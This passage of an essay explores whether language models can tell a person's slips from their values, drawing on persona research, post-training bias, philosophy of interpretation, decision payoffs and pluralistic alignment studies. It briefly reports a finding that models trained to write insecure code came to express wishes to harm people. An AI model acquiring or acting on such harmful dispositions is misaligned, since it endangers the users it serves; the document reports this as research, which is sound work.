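Most people use assistants rather than base models, and an assistant may call Dana's purchase a slip every time. This consistency comes from post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a base model learns to simulate many personas, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. The three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude assistants, and they credit the underlying ideas to Andreas, janus, Shanahan and others.

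The account also holds that training on an input paired with a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply. Marks and colleagues use this to explain some otherwise odd results. For example, models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests also began to express a wish to harm people, because someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious. The effect went away when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, since a helpful person would then write it too.

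Training on matters that have nothing to do with Dana could therefore change how an assistant interprets her. An assistant trained to be careful, moderate and professional may also acquire such a character's view of concert tickets. Lu and colleagues, whom Marks and colleagues cite, found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. The Assistant lies at one extreme, near helpful, professional human characters, and emotional conversations can move a model away from it. This suggests that the default interpreter of Dana's purchase is closer to the adviser than to the musician, and that it may shift if she is upset when she asks. Nobody in this work tested how the Assistant divides behaviour into values and mistakes, so both points are inferences. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how completely their account explains what assistants do.

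In the formula, post-training puts most of the weight on one interpreter in almost every context. Kang and colleagues similarly say that the personality of a post-trained model becomes largely independent of the conversation. If the adviser gets a weight of 0.9 and the other two get 0.05 each, the chance of a slip is 0.75. If the musician gets the 0.9 instead, the chance is about 0.16. The two assistants would each be consistent from day to day, but they would disagree about Dana. They could have learned from identical text and differ only because of what their developers did afterwards.

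Developers increasingly make this choice in writing. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, a document that sets out the character it wants, and Marks and colleagues describe it as partly an attempt to create a new archetype for an AI assistant. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) go further in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution of values, had another language model write short first-person reflections based on it, and inserted these into about 10% of the documents that their models trained on. They then tested the models on dilemmas, including one in which an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and has to choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available to patients.

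The models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The comparison models, including one given the same reflections only near the end of training, ranked learning and creativity highest, although all the models had the same post-training. The models were small, with 3 billion parameters, and the test measured which values guided their own choices, not how they interpret other people. Still, it shows that an assistant's values can depend on what a developer writes and when in training the model is given it.

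Minder and colleagues also describe the ordinary assistant, whose persona nobody planned in such detail, as "the nearest available interpolation of voices" in its training text. An unplanned mixture is still a set of weights on those voices, and the developer produced it by choosing the training data.

Post-training also changes a model's predictions of what people will do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs, each a base model and its post-trained version, on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. When both models received the same plain text, the base model still predicted better about five times as often as the post-trained one, so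 prompt format does not fully explain the difference.

The result reversed in settings where people act more as theory recommends. The post-trained models won 4.1 comparisons for every loss on one-shot games, and 2.2 for every loss on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a normative bias, which makes them better at predicting behaviour people approve of than behaviour people show when they bluff or retaliate.

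Such a bias could distort the inversion method, in which a model scores how well each candidate set of values predicts what the person did. Suppose Dana is equally likely beforehand to be a saver or a concert lover, and a concert lover would buy the ticket with probability 0.8. A base model might give a saver a 0.2 chance of buying it anyway, which makes the probability that Dana is a saver who slipped 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 20%. A post-trained model that underestimates how often savers give in might put a saver's chance of buying at 0.05, which lowers the probability of a slip to about 6% and makes Dana look more like a concert lover. These numbers are invented too, and Shapira and colleagues studied predictions in games, not judgements about mistakes. An error in this direction is plausible, though, and few people would expect it from an assistant that sounds like a financial adviser.

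### What a decomposition reveals about whoever made it

Armstrong and Mindermann anticipated much of this before language models were in wide use. They collected evidence that human judgements about rationality could easily have been different for reasons unrelated to the person being judged. In a 1984 study, Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways, and attributed this to their cultures' different ideas of what a person is, rather than to differences in knowledge. If that is correct, giving everyone the same facts would not make them agree.

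People within one culture disagree as well. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices under risk. In its usual version, people first choose between a certain million dollars and a gamble that offers a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and try for five million in the second. Under standard decision theory, this is inconsistent, because the second choice is the first with the same 89% chance of a million removed from both options. But someone might think it reasonable to give up a chance at more money for certainty, so the same choices can be read as a mistake or as an expression of what people value. Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about which answer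 was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one side.

People's judgements about themselves are no more stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Schuman and Ludwig in which merely changing the order of the questions altered how people assessed their own values, and conclude that a decomposition reflects its maker's culture, personality and past, as well as how the issue was presented. For the same reason, they reject simply using people's own assessments of their rationality.

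In their paper, this supports the conjecture that any sensible decomposition needs a lot of information beyond the behaviour itself. A language model's training text contains that information for a vast number of interpreters at once, so all that is missing is an instruction specifying which one to use. That instruction can be short. Picking one interpreter out of a million takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Armstrong is right that the remaining assumption is tiny compared with a full account of human biases. But a single bit is enough to switch from the adviser to the musician, and a program that manages Dana's savings would behave very differently after the switch.

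### Asking the model which interpreter is right

If the model knows so much about people, perhaps it also knows whose judgement to trust. The trouble is that its answer to this question comes from the same authors. In a new context c′, the probability that the model gives to interpreter i being right is

P(i is right | c′) = Σⱼ P(j | c′) P(i is right | j)

where j runs over the interpreters again. If each interpreter thinks that its own way of reading people is the right one, every term drops out except the one where j = i, and the right-hand side becomes P(i | c′). The model then simply reports the weights that the context gave it. In a context that favours the adviser, the adviser will seem the best judge of Dana with probability 0.6, and in a context that favours the musician the same question gives 0.2.

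More careful wording does not remove the ambiguity. A user might ask for the wisest interpreter, or the one with the most relevant expertise. But advisers know more about savings, musicians know more about what a concert can mean to someone, and the interpreters disagree about which knowledge is relevant. Asking how to settle that disagreement leads to another sum of the same form.

The regress is less absolute if interpreters partly trust one another, as real people do. For example, the adviser may think a counsellor is a better judge of regret. If the user asks repeatedly, using the weights from each round in the next, the starting weights can lose their influence, and the process can settle on the interpreters that other trusted interpreters trust. The result would be more stable, but it would still measure reputation among people who write, and letting reputation settle the matter would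 itself be a normative assumption.

Another shortcut is to skip the question of who is right and take the model's most probable verdict. Training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text. If 70% of writers in the relevant context call purchases like Dana's a slip, a perfect model assigns that verdict a 70% probability, whether or not those writers are right. Frequency in text is also a skewed measure of opinion. Someone who posts every day counts for more than someone who never writes, and people probably write more about purchases they regret than about ones that pleased them.

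Shanahan and colleagues describe a factual version of this problem. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may confidently state that France are the champions, because its training text reflects France's win in 2018. Anyone can correct this error by looking up the result. No similar record exists for Dana, so every model could keep misreading people like her in the same way, and no one could show it.

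### How far the parallel with the theorem goes

The argument resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but the ambiguity it brings back is much smaller. In the theorem, any reward function fits Dana's behaviour, including one on which she cares only about stamps. In the formula, the model's answer is an average of the interpreters' judgments, so it always stays within their range. With the three interpreters above, the chance of a slip stays between 0.1 and 0.8 whatever the weights. If they all give almost no probability to the hypothesis that Dana hates concerts and always acts against her own wishes, the average does too. The weights do not matter when interpreters agree, and hardly any interpreter would conclude that Kasparov wanted to lose to Deep Blue.

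More evidence about Dana can also narrow the range, whereas in the theorem the observer already knows everything she would do and the ambiguity remains. If Dana turns down a refund, the adviser may lower the chance of a slip from 0.8 to 0.4, and then no set of weights gives a verdict of "slip" unless the musician or the counsellor raises their estimate. The remaining disagreements are about what undisputed facts mean, such as whether her regret is insight or guilt. Researchers can measure how often interpreters differ that much by varying the prompt or the persona.

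The range is less safe than this makes it sound. It contains only readings that people have held or that an author could plausibly invent, but people have held some terrible ones. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright described a mental illness, which he named drapetomania, that supposedly caused enslaved people to run away. His diagnosis is a decomposition that classes the wish to be free as a malfunction, and he presented it in the respectable medical prose of his day. A model trained on nineteenth-century text would have learned this interpreter along with the abolitionists who opposed him, and the context would determine which of them it imitated. A prompt can also raise the weight of interpreters that are normally negligible, since a story can have a narrator who believes almost anything. The protection against bizarre readings therefore depends on the context being ordinary.

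The argument about interpreters is also weaker than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it depends on empirical claims about how much authors disagree and how strongly context affects the weights. Either factor could turn out to matter less than the argument's supporters expect.

### Whether the argument condemns human judges too

One reply is that if a contingent choice of interpreter disqualifies a language model, it also disqualifies Dana's oldest friend, who grew up in a particular culture, with a particular history, and has no neutral standpoint either. It would disqualify every judge, doctor and parent too. Yet people seem able to tell when a friend has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the problem applies to people as well, since their theorem covers human observers.

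The reply refutes the conclusion that a model's verdict about Dana is worthless, because a judgement can be good even if the judge might have had different standards. It does not refute the narrower claim that the text leaves the choice of interpreter open, which is true of the friend as well. The friend's upbringing made that choice for her, while a developer or a prompt makes it for the model.

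Some differences between the two remain. Dana knows that her friend disapproves of debt and loves live music, and she can discount the advice accordingly, as she would with her thrifty father. She can't identify a model's interpreter in this way, and it may change with the wording of her question, although people are not perfectly stable either, as Schuman and Ludwig found. Dana can also ask several friends, who will be wrong in different ways. If millions of people consult one assistant, any bias in the interpreter its company chose affects all of them. These differences are reasons for developers to say which interpreter they have chosen, but they do not show that human judgement has a better foundation.

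Another proposal is to let Dana choose the interpreter, which is attractive in practice because it is her life and the developer no longer has to decide. But she might choose the musician on the day of the sale and the adviser the next morning. Whoever builds the system would then have to decide which choice expresses what she wants and which is a mistake. This is the original problem again, now about her choice of interpreter instead of a ticket.

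The premise that nothing in the text shows which weights are right can mean two things. There may be correct weights that the text doesn't reveal, in which case the model may be confidently wrong about Dana. Or, as some philosophers hold about interpretation in general, there may be no single correct reading for the weights to pick out, in which case the adviser and the musician can disagree without either having made an error.

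## The view that no single correct interpretation is needed

On the third view, somebody has to choose how a language model interprets Dana's purchase, but this does not defeat the project. Two independent arguments support this view. The first is philosophical: there may be no single correct interpretation of a person for the model to miss. The second is that a program managing Dana's money has to pick an action, and one action can be sensible under several interpretations of her.

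### Translating an unknown language

The philosophical argument starts with W. V. O. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives his best-known example. A translator meets a speaker of an unknown language, a rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at other animals and asking "gavagai?". The speaker agrees when the animal is a rabbit and disagrees when it is an owl. A second translator could guess "undetached rabbit part" and pass the same tests, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of one.

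Quine held that all facts about meaning are facts about observable behaviour, so when the behaviour fits two translations, nothing makes one of them the correct one. Someone who took this view of values could say that Dana saved, bought a ticket and expressed regret, and that there is no further fact about whether she slipped. But this argument would also make the anti-rational reading of Dana no worse than the others, which most people would not like to accept.

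Quine's student Donald Davidson used a principle that excludes such readings. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argued that an interpreter has to work out what a speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes at the same time. Under the principle of charity, which is itself a normative assumption, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and has beliefs and desires broadly like the interpreter's own. The interpreter then looks for the reading that makes the speaker's behaviour most intelligible, and that reading sometimes includes a false belief.

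In *Davidson*, Harnay and Rème trace Davidson's interest in interpretation to choice experiments at Stanford in the 1950s, where the wording of the options influenced what people chose. A theory of choice was therefore incomplete if it ignored what the options meant to people.

Even with charity, an interpreter has some freedom. Suppose someone calls emeralds blue. An interpreter can decide that the person means green by "blue" and is right about their color, or means blue and is wrong. Davidson thought that nothing in the world settles which interpretation is right. Dana's regret leaves a similar choice. An interpreter can take "regret" in its usual sense and conclude that the purchase was a mistake, or treat the purchase as a sign of her values and conclude that she means something closer to embarrassment.

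Davidson compared this freedom to the choice between measuring temperature in Fahrenheit and in Celsius. The comparison doesn't fit Dana's case well. A formula converts one scale into the other, so two people with different thermometers can still agree on whether to wear a coat. The financial adviser and the touring musician disagree about whether to help Dana buy the next ticket, and no conversion between their interpretations removes that disagreement.

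### What the physical facts about a person could settle

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, expected less freedom in interpretation than Davidson did. He asked what all the physical facts about a man called Karl would settle about his beliefs, desires and meanings, and proposed six constraints on an acceptable interpretation. Two matter most for Dana. Lewis's version of charity requires the interpreter to give Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, allowing for his evidence and circumstances. The rationalisation principle requires these beliefs and desires to give Karl good reasons for what he does. The interpretation on which Dana always does the opposite of what she wants violates this second constraint.

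Lewis doubted that two interpretations could satisfy all six constraints perfectly and still differ radically. If someone found such a pair, Lewis would conclude that a constraint was missing. He did allow for mild indeterminacy where the person's own mind is unsettled, as in "the confused desires of the compulsive thief". Dana may be in a similar position. If she is, whether she slipped has no yes-or-no answer, and a model that replied "partly" would be accurate.

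Lewis wrote in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that he had stated his problem "in an unduly individualistic way". *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott 2021) explains his later position. A physical state is a particular belief or desire because of what that state typically does across people, so Karl can have a desire that works abnormally in his case. This would give the idea of a slip a factual basis. Dana might have been in a state that leads most people to save, but that failed to do so in front of a countdown clock. Whether this was a slip would then depend on what counts as typical, which Elliott leaves open.

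Lewis and Davidson hoped that decision theory would help an interpreter get started. Some of its theorems show that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, an observer can calculate how strong their beliefs and desires are. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that every existing theorem has at least one of three problems: it allows several incompatible interpretations, it demands more consistency than people have, or it requires information about preferences that nobody could get from the physical facts alone.

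The theorem Lewis and Davidson relied on, for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, has the first defect. Preferences in Jeffrey's theory fix only the product of an outcome's probability and its utility. Suppose this product is 0.3 for a wonderful night at the concert. Dana might think such a night is 60% likely and value it at 0.5, or think it is 30% likely and value it at 1. If the true chance is 30%, she bought the ticket on a false belief in the first case and an accurate one in the second, but her preferences would be the same. We could restore a unique ranking of a person's beliefs by assuming that for anything they want, there is something they want more, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find this assumption psychologically doubtful.

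Elliott reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Even an ideally rational agent's choices and sensory evidence fit radically different sets of beliefs and desires, so an interpreter has to rule out some of them in advance. Elliott says that if several of the remaining interpretations tie for best, the usual approach is to treat the truth as indeterminate between them.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson do not accept that conclusion for people in general. They assume there is a fact about what a person believes and desires, and argue only that an interpreter who relies on decision theory cannot discover it. They also set aside theories on which interpreters partly construct beliefs and desires. Someone who shares their assumption can think that Dana either slipped or didn't, though perhaps no interpreter can tell which. For such a person, the third view has to rest on the practical argument.

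### Two patterns in the same behaviour

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives the third view its clearest philosophical support. He starts with six pictures, each made of 900 dots. A program printed the same row of black bars in each picture and added a different amount of random noise. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot. "Black bars, except for these dots" is shorter when there are few exceptions, but in the noisiest picture there are so many that the description is no shorter than the full list.

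He then applies this to people. Brown and Jones have accounts of a woman called Ella that are alike overall but differ in detail, and both accounts predict her behaviour well. When their predictions conflict, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones, and neither finds anything in the other's successes that would improve his own account. Each treats his failures as noise. Dennett thinks that the two accounts can describe "two different, but equally real, patterns", and that no deeper fact makes one of them the correct account of Ella. The observer chooses between them on practical grounds.

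In a footnote, Dennett describes two people who agree about everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He says there is no answer to which machine it really is. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is in the same position. On Dennett's account, the adviser sees a saver and treats the ticket as noise, while the musician sees a music lover and treats the talk of a house as noise, and both patterns could be real.

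Dennett rejects some interpretations because their defenders need ever stranger excuses. His example is the claim that Ella took the bullets for chocolates in foil and so didn't believe the gun was loaded. The anti-rational reading of Dana is a harder case, since it is as accurate as a sensible reading and about as short. Dennett's test of compression therefore doesn't exclude it, but his presumption of rationality does. He builds that presumption into the "intentional stance", his name for treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires. So his view also needs a normative assumption, although the adviser and the musician share it.

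Brain scans could make some interpretations of Dana much less likely, for example by showing that the clock had frightened her, but somebody would still have to decide whether a choice made in fright can express her values. In an online discussion of value learning, one participant raised a further difficulty with looking inside an agent to find its preferences, using the example of a robot whose source code an observer can read. Perhaps no variable or module in the code stands for the robot's preferences, because "preferences" is a function of many variables that only onlookers ever compute. Someone replied that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot, as they are when people interpret one another, but that they might still turn out to be a natural way to describe it.

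The blog post *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* treats the intentional stance as a family of strategies for learning about, modelling and dealing with people. It warns that a system trained only to predict would move towards descriptions more detailed than those people use to talk about values. A program could then predict Dana's purchases very accurately without any concept that matches "saving for a house".

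A program can clearly fail Dana even if no single interpretation of what she wants is correct. For example, it fails her if it spends her savings on something she has no use for under any acceptable interpretation. So a realist goes too far in objecting that if nothing settles what Dana wants, nothing settles whether the program has served her badly. We can still judge the program by comparing what it does with several interpretations, though this standard is looser.

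### One action for several readings

The practical argument does not depend on this philosophy. Suppose another ticket sale is coming, and Dana's program can block the purchase, remind her about the house fund, or do nothing. The invented payoffs below depend on whether buying would be a slip.

| Action | If she is slipping | If she is not |
|---|---|---|
| Block the purchase | +10 | −20 |
| Send a reminder | +4 | −1 |
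| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability of a slip. The expected payoffs are

block: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

remind: 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

The reminder beats doing nothing when 5p − 1 > 0, or p > 0.2. Blocking beats the reminder when 30p − 20 > 5p − 1, or p > 0.76. Between these values the reminder is best. The two contexts that weighted the interpreters differently gave probabilities of 0.32 and 0.60, which both lie in this range. The program should therefore use the reminder in both cases, even though the wording of the prompt changed the likelier reading from "sound choice" to "slip".

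However, the separate interpreters do not all recommend the reminder. The musician puts the chance of a slip at 0.1, the counsellor at 0.5 and the adviser at 0.8. These estimates give the following expected payoffs.

| Action | Musician | Counsellor | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the purchase | −17 | −5 | 4 |
| Send a reminder | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The musician would do nothing, and the adviser would block the purchase, but the reminder is close to the best action by all three interpreters' standards. It is half a point worse than the musician's favourite action and one point worse than the adviser's, while blocking is 17 points worse than the musician's favourite and doing nothing is 4 points worse than the adviser's. Whatever weights a prompt gives to the three interpreters, the program loses at most one point by sending a reminder. This is because the gap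 between the reminder and the best action is zero for p between 0.2 and 0.76 and grows steadily outside that range, so it is largest at one of the extremes, 0.1 or 0.8.

This is the strongest form of the practical argument, because it only requires the interpreters to find the same action tolerable, even if they disagree about Dana and about which action is best. Many everyday decisions probably meet this requirement, since a helper can often do something mild and reversible.

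### Keeping several interpretations, and asking

Some AI researchers want models to keep several points of view instead of converging on one. Sorensen and colleagues describe three versions of this idea in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable. A steerable model faithfully takes on a particular perspective when asked to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

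The three kinds of assistant would treat Dana's purchase differently. An Overton-pluralistic assistant would tell her that some people would see a slip and others a good use of her money, and explain why. A steerable assistant would answer as an adviser if she asked it to. A distributionally pluralistic assistant would call the purchase a slip in 60% of its replies if 60% of the chosen population would call it one. This is useful for simulating a survey, but Dana would see only one reply and might not know that it was sampled from a distribution of views.

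Later work has built such systems. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, Modular Pluralism, in which a general model works with several models that represent particular communities, and another model combines their answers into a summary. The paper's own method trains one small model to give several perspectives by itself. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation, in which a model adopts one user's values, as a kind of steerable pluralism. Personalisation suits a program that works only for Dana, but the program then has to know her values.

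These proposals mostly concern what a model writes, and a reply can include three interpretations of Dana. A program that acts for her can also consider several interpretations in its reasoning, as in the reminder example, but it needs a rule for choosing one action based on them, such as whether to make a payment.

The program could also ask Dana. A commenter on the post about Armstrong's research agenda proposed that a system should collect all the generalisations that seem reasonable, construct cases where they give different answers, and ask people about those cases until few generalisations remain. A good question for Dana is whether she would want the ticket at the same price if it stayed on sale for a month. The adviser expects her to say no, and the musician expects her to say yes.

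The payoffs show what an answer could be worth. At p = 0.60, the reminder has an expected payoff of 2. If the program could learn for certain whether she was slipping, it would block the purchase when she was and do nothing when she wasn't, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 = 6. A perfect answer is therefore worth 4 points. Suppose instead that Dana's answer is right 80% of the time, whichever is true. The program should then block the purchase if her answer points to a slip and send a reminder if it doesn't, which is worth

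(0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 20) + (0.12 × 4 − 0.32 × 1) = 3.36

Asking still helps, but the gain falls to 1.36. The 80% figure is itself a normative assumption about how well Dana knows her own mind. The post's author replied to the commenter that people can't reliably tell an AI in writing what they value, even with prompting, and that wanting to protect their self-image can make them say foolish things about distant situations.

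Dana's answer can also count as an instruction. If she tells the program to remind her but never to block her, it can obey without deciding whether her instruction expresses her deepest values, much as a bank obeys a customer. This works well if her instructions are consistent, but conflicting ones raise the same problem as letting her choose the interpreter. A cooling-off rule that she sets in advance would reduce such conflicts, but only by giving priority to what she wanted when she made the rule.

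### Where the practical argument fails

The safe range depends on having a mild option. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 leaves its limits at 0.2 and 0.76, although the largest possible loss grows from 1 point to 1,000. But serious decisions often have no mild option like the reminder. Suppose Dana tells the program at 11.55 p.m. to put her whole house fund into a friend's music venue. The offer ends at midnight and the money isn't refundable. Paying is worth +50 if she means it and −50 if she is slipping, and refusing is worth 0. The program should pay when p is below 0.5. It pays at 0.32 and refuses at 0.60, so the wording of the prompt determines whether her savings are spent.

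A mild option can also be too weak to help. If Dana ignores most reminders and finds them irritating, a reminder might be worth +1 when she is slipping and −2 when she isn't. Its expected payoff is then 3p − 2, and the safe range disappears. The program should do nothing when p is below two thirds and block the purchase when p is above that.

The payoffs themselves need an interpretation. Setting the payoff for wrongly blocking a purchase at −20 assumes a view about how much Dana minds interference, which the adviser and the musician would probably dispute. Comparing payoffs across readings is harder still. Rescaling rewards leaves choices unchanged, so a saver's behaviour can't show whether avoiding a slip is worth 10 or 30 on the scale that measures a concert lover's disappointment. This makes no difference while the program uses only one reading, but it matters when the program averages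 over two. If the payoffs in the "slipping" column become 30 and 12, blocking beats the reminder when p is above 0.51, so at the probability of 0.60 the program would now block her.

Agreement on actions can also hide disagreement that will matter later. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tests language models on organisations' decisions, scoring both the decisions and whether the models follow the organisation's way of reaching them. In one domain, models with very different process scores made similarly accurate decisions. Two programs could likewise send Dana the same reminders for years and then treat the midnight offer in opposite ways.

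Finally, someone has to decide which interpreters count as plausible. Adding a strict believer in thrift, who puts the chance of a slip at 0.98, raises the reminder's maximum loss from 1 point to 5.5. If the musician and the counsellor are left out, blocking becomes the best action. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* asks for all "reasonable" answers, while *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the same range as the socially acceptable viewpoints. These tests differ, since Cartwright's diagnosis of people who fled slavery was acceptable to many of his white contemporaries but was never reasonable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that developers state whose judgements define success, for example those of a country or a subgroup. This makes the choice visible, but the developers still have to make it.

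Choosing which interpreters belong on the list does seem easier than picking one. We can exclude Cartwright's reading and the anti-rational Dana without deciding whether advisers understand people better than musicians do, and people who disagree about Dana could agree on most of the exclusions. A few doubtful cases will rarely change what the program should do about a small purchase, but one more interpreter can change the decision about the midnight offer. How often that happens depends on how widely a model's readings of the same behaviour vary in practice.

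## How far a model's interpretations differ by prompt, persona and language

Suppose someone asks a language model about Dana's ticket a hundred times, with small changes of wording, and sixty of the replies call the purchase a mistake. The disagreement could be noise from random sampling, which averaging enough replies removes. It could also come from irrelevant details of the prompt, such as which verdict the question names first. Or the model may have learned different personas, such as an adviser and a musician, that each judge many people consistently, with the context determining which one answers. Only this last explanation fully supports the argument that the ambiguity returns, because the personas would still disagree after any amount of averaging and rewording.

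Sixty replies out of a hundred look the same in all three cases, but asking about two people in one reply can separate them. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of the verdict "slip". If the verdicts are independent noise, both people get it in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of replies. Now suppose that a single interpreter writes each reply, that the musician, the adviser and the counsellor have the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 from the earlier example, and that each of them judges the second person as they judge Dana. The figure is then

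0.2 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 44%

The extra eight points are the sign of a consistent outlook.

### Whether models assume that people are rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, gave five models from 2024 two tasks. In the first, the models predicted which of two gambles a person would choose, for example $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The 9,831 problems came from a large dataset of human choices, and at least 15 people had answered each one. The researchers either asked the model for only an answer or told it to think step by step. They compared its predictions with people's actual choices and with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average.

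People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.28 with the rule when it answered directly and 0.94 when it reasoned first. An appendix table on sampling temperature gives 0.54 for what seems to be the same condition, and the paper doesn't reconcile the figures, but GPT-4-Turbo showed a similar rise, from 0.41 to 0.93. Reasoning made GPT-4o's predictions only a little more like people's real choices, raising the correlation between the two from 0.48 to 0.61. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o expected less rational choices, and these predictions were closer to what people had done.

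The second task was to infer preferences from choices. Someone picks one of several sets of sweets, and the observer judges how strongly the choice suggests that the person likes a particular sweet, X. Choosing X alone over a set of two other sweets is stronger evidence than taking X when nothing else was on offer. The models compared every pair of 47 such choices, and the researchers turned the comparisons into a ranking to compare with one that people had made in an earlier experiment.

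| Model | Match with the best-average rule: direct | Step by step | Match with people's inferences: direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

The match was weaker when the experiment used electric shocks instead of sweets, and GPT-4o's best figure fell to 0.87. This is still the best experimental support for Armstrong's claim that models have absorbed people's way of inferring what others want. The models that reasoned before answering also shared a flaw that psychologists had already found in people, who expect others to be more rational than they are. Like a post-trained model that underestimates lapses, such a model would tend to conclude that Dana loves concerts.

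The theory of choice behind the second task leaves little room for her to slip. The probability of choosing option j is

exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

where Uⱼ is the total value of the items in option j. If Dana values the house fund at 2 and the ticket at 1, she buys the ticket with probability e / (e + e²), or about 27%. She can go wrong, but only at random, and a countdown clock makes no difference. Nobody asked the models whether a choice was a mistake, so the high correlations come from a task in which every choice counts as evidence of a preference.

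Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's direct answers. In the best fit, the model mostly treated people as weighing the odds correctly and otherwise ignored the odds. The gap between its direct and reasoned answers therefore looks more like careless reading than a different view of people. Varying the age and gender of the person making the choice did not change the overall pattern. The prompt could still have a large effect on how a model interprets Dana's purchase, since a request for step-by-step reasoning might make the purchase look more deliberate.

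### Assigned personalities

In *PHAnToM*, Tan, Yeo and colleagues (2024) told five models to imagine being a person with one of eight traits, such as agreeableness or psychopathy, and then to answer questions about conversations that some characters had partly missed. The models had to work out which characters had access to a piece of information, which could answer a question about it, and what the absent characters believed. The first two tasks had 3,571 items each and the third had 993.

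Llama 2 scored 54.6 out of 100 at judging which characters could answer a question when it had no persona, but 21.6 with a manipulative, "Machiavellian" persona. Random guessing would score about 50, so the model was probably giving one answer nearly every time. The same persona raised its scores on the other two tasks by 6.3 and 4.1 points. Another model, Falcon, had scores that never changed by more than 1.8 points on any task. Tan and colleagues write that psychopathy and Machiavellianism lowered performance across all tasks, but in their results neither trait lowered any model's score on the questions about beliefs.

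These questions have right answers, so a persona can only make the model more or less accurate. With a manipulative persona, accuracy fell sharply on one task and rose slightly on the others, which looks like sensitivity to the prompt rather than a distinct way of reading people. However, a different set of trait descriptions changed the scores of one model, Mistral, by at most 1.6 points, so the effects do not depend entirely on the exact words. The models were small or old, and GPT-3.5 got only 9.6% of the belief questions right even without a persona.

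### The language of the question

Psychologists often sort explanations of behaviour by whether they cite the person's character or the situation. Either kind can attribute the behaviour to the person's values or to a mistake, as four explanations of Dana's purchase show.

| | Cites her character | Cites the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Value | she loves live music | the band visits her city once in ten years |
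| Mistake | she is impulsive | a countdown clock rushed her |

A model that switches from explaining the purchase by Dana's character to explaining it by her situation may therefore still see it as either a mistake or an expression of what she values. But the switch changes what a helper would do about a mistake. If Dana is impulsive, she may need a spending limit, but if the clock on her screen rushed her, she may only need it removed.

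Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the same psychological tests in Chinese and English, collecting 100 responses per test in each language. In Chinese, the answers showed more "holistic" thinking, which includes explaining behaviour by its circumstances. An MIT Sloan press release, *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), illustrates the difference with a colleague's error, which one observer blames on the colleague and another on the workload or unclear instructions. When the researchers told GPT to take the role of a Chinese person, its English answers became more like its Chinese ones.

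Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that each test had only 4 to 12 items and that Lu and colleagues had used only two models. They wrote new items, since the originals were not public, and tested eight models. To test explanations of behaviour, they had the models rate 30 short scenarios per language on a seven-point scale. They found no overall effect of language (p = 0.25), though GPT, ERNIE and Qwen each showed a significant one. They concluded that the reported tendencies are artefacts of particular models and tasks. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the original, rejected their critique on the ground that it did not fundamentally challenge the conclusions.

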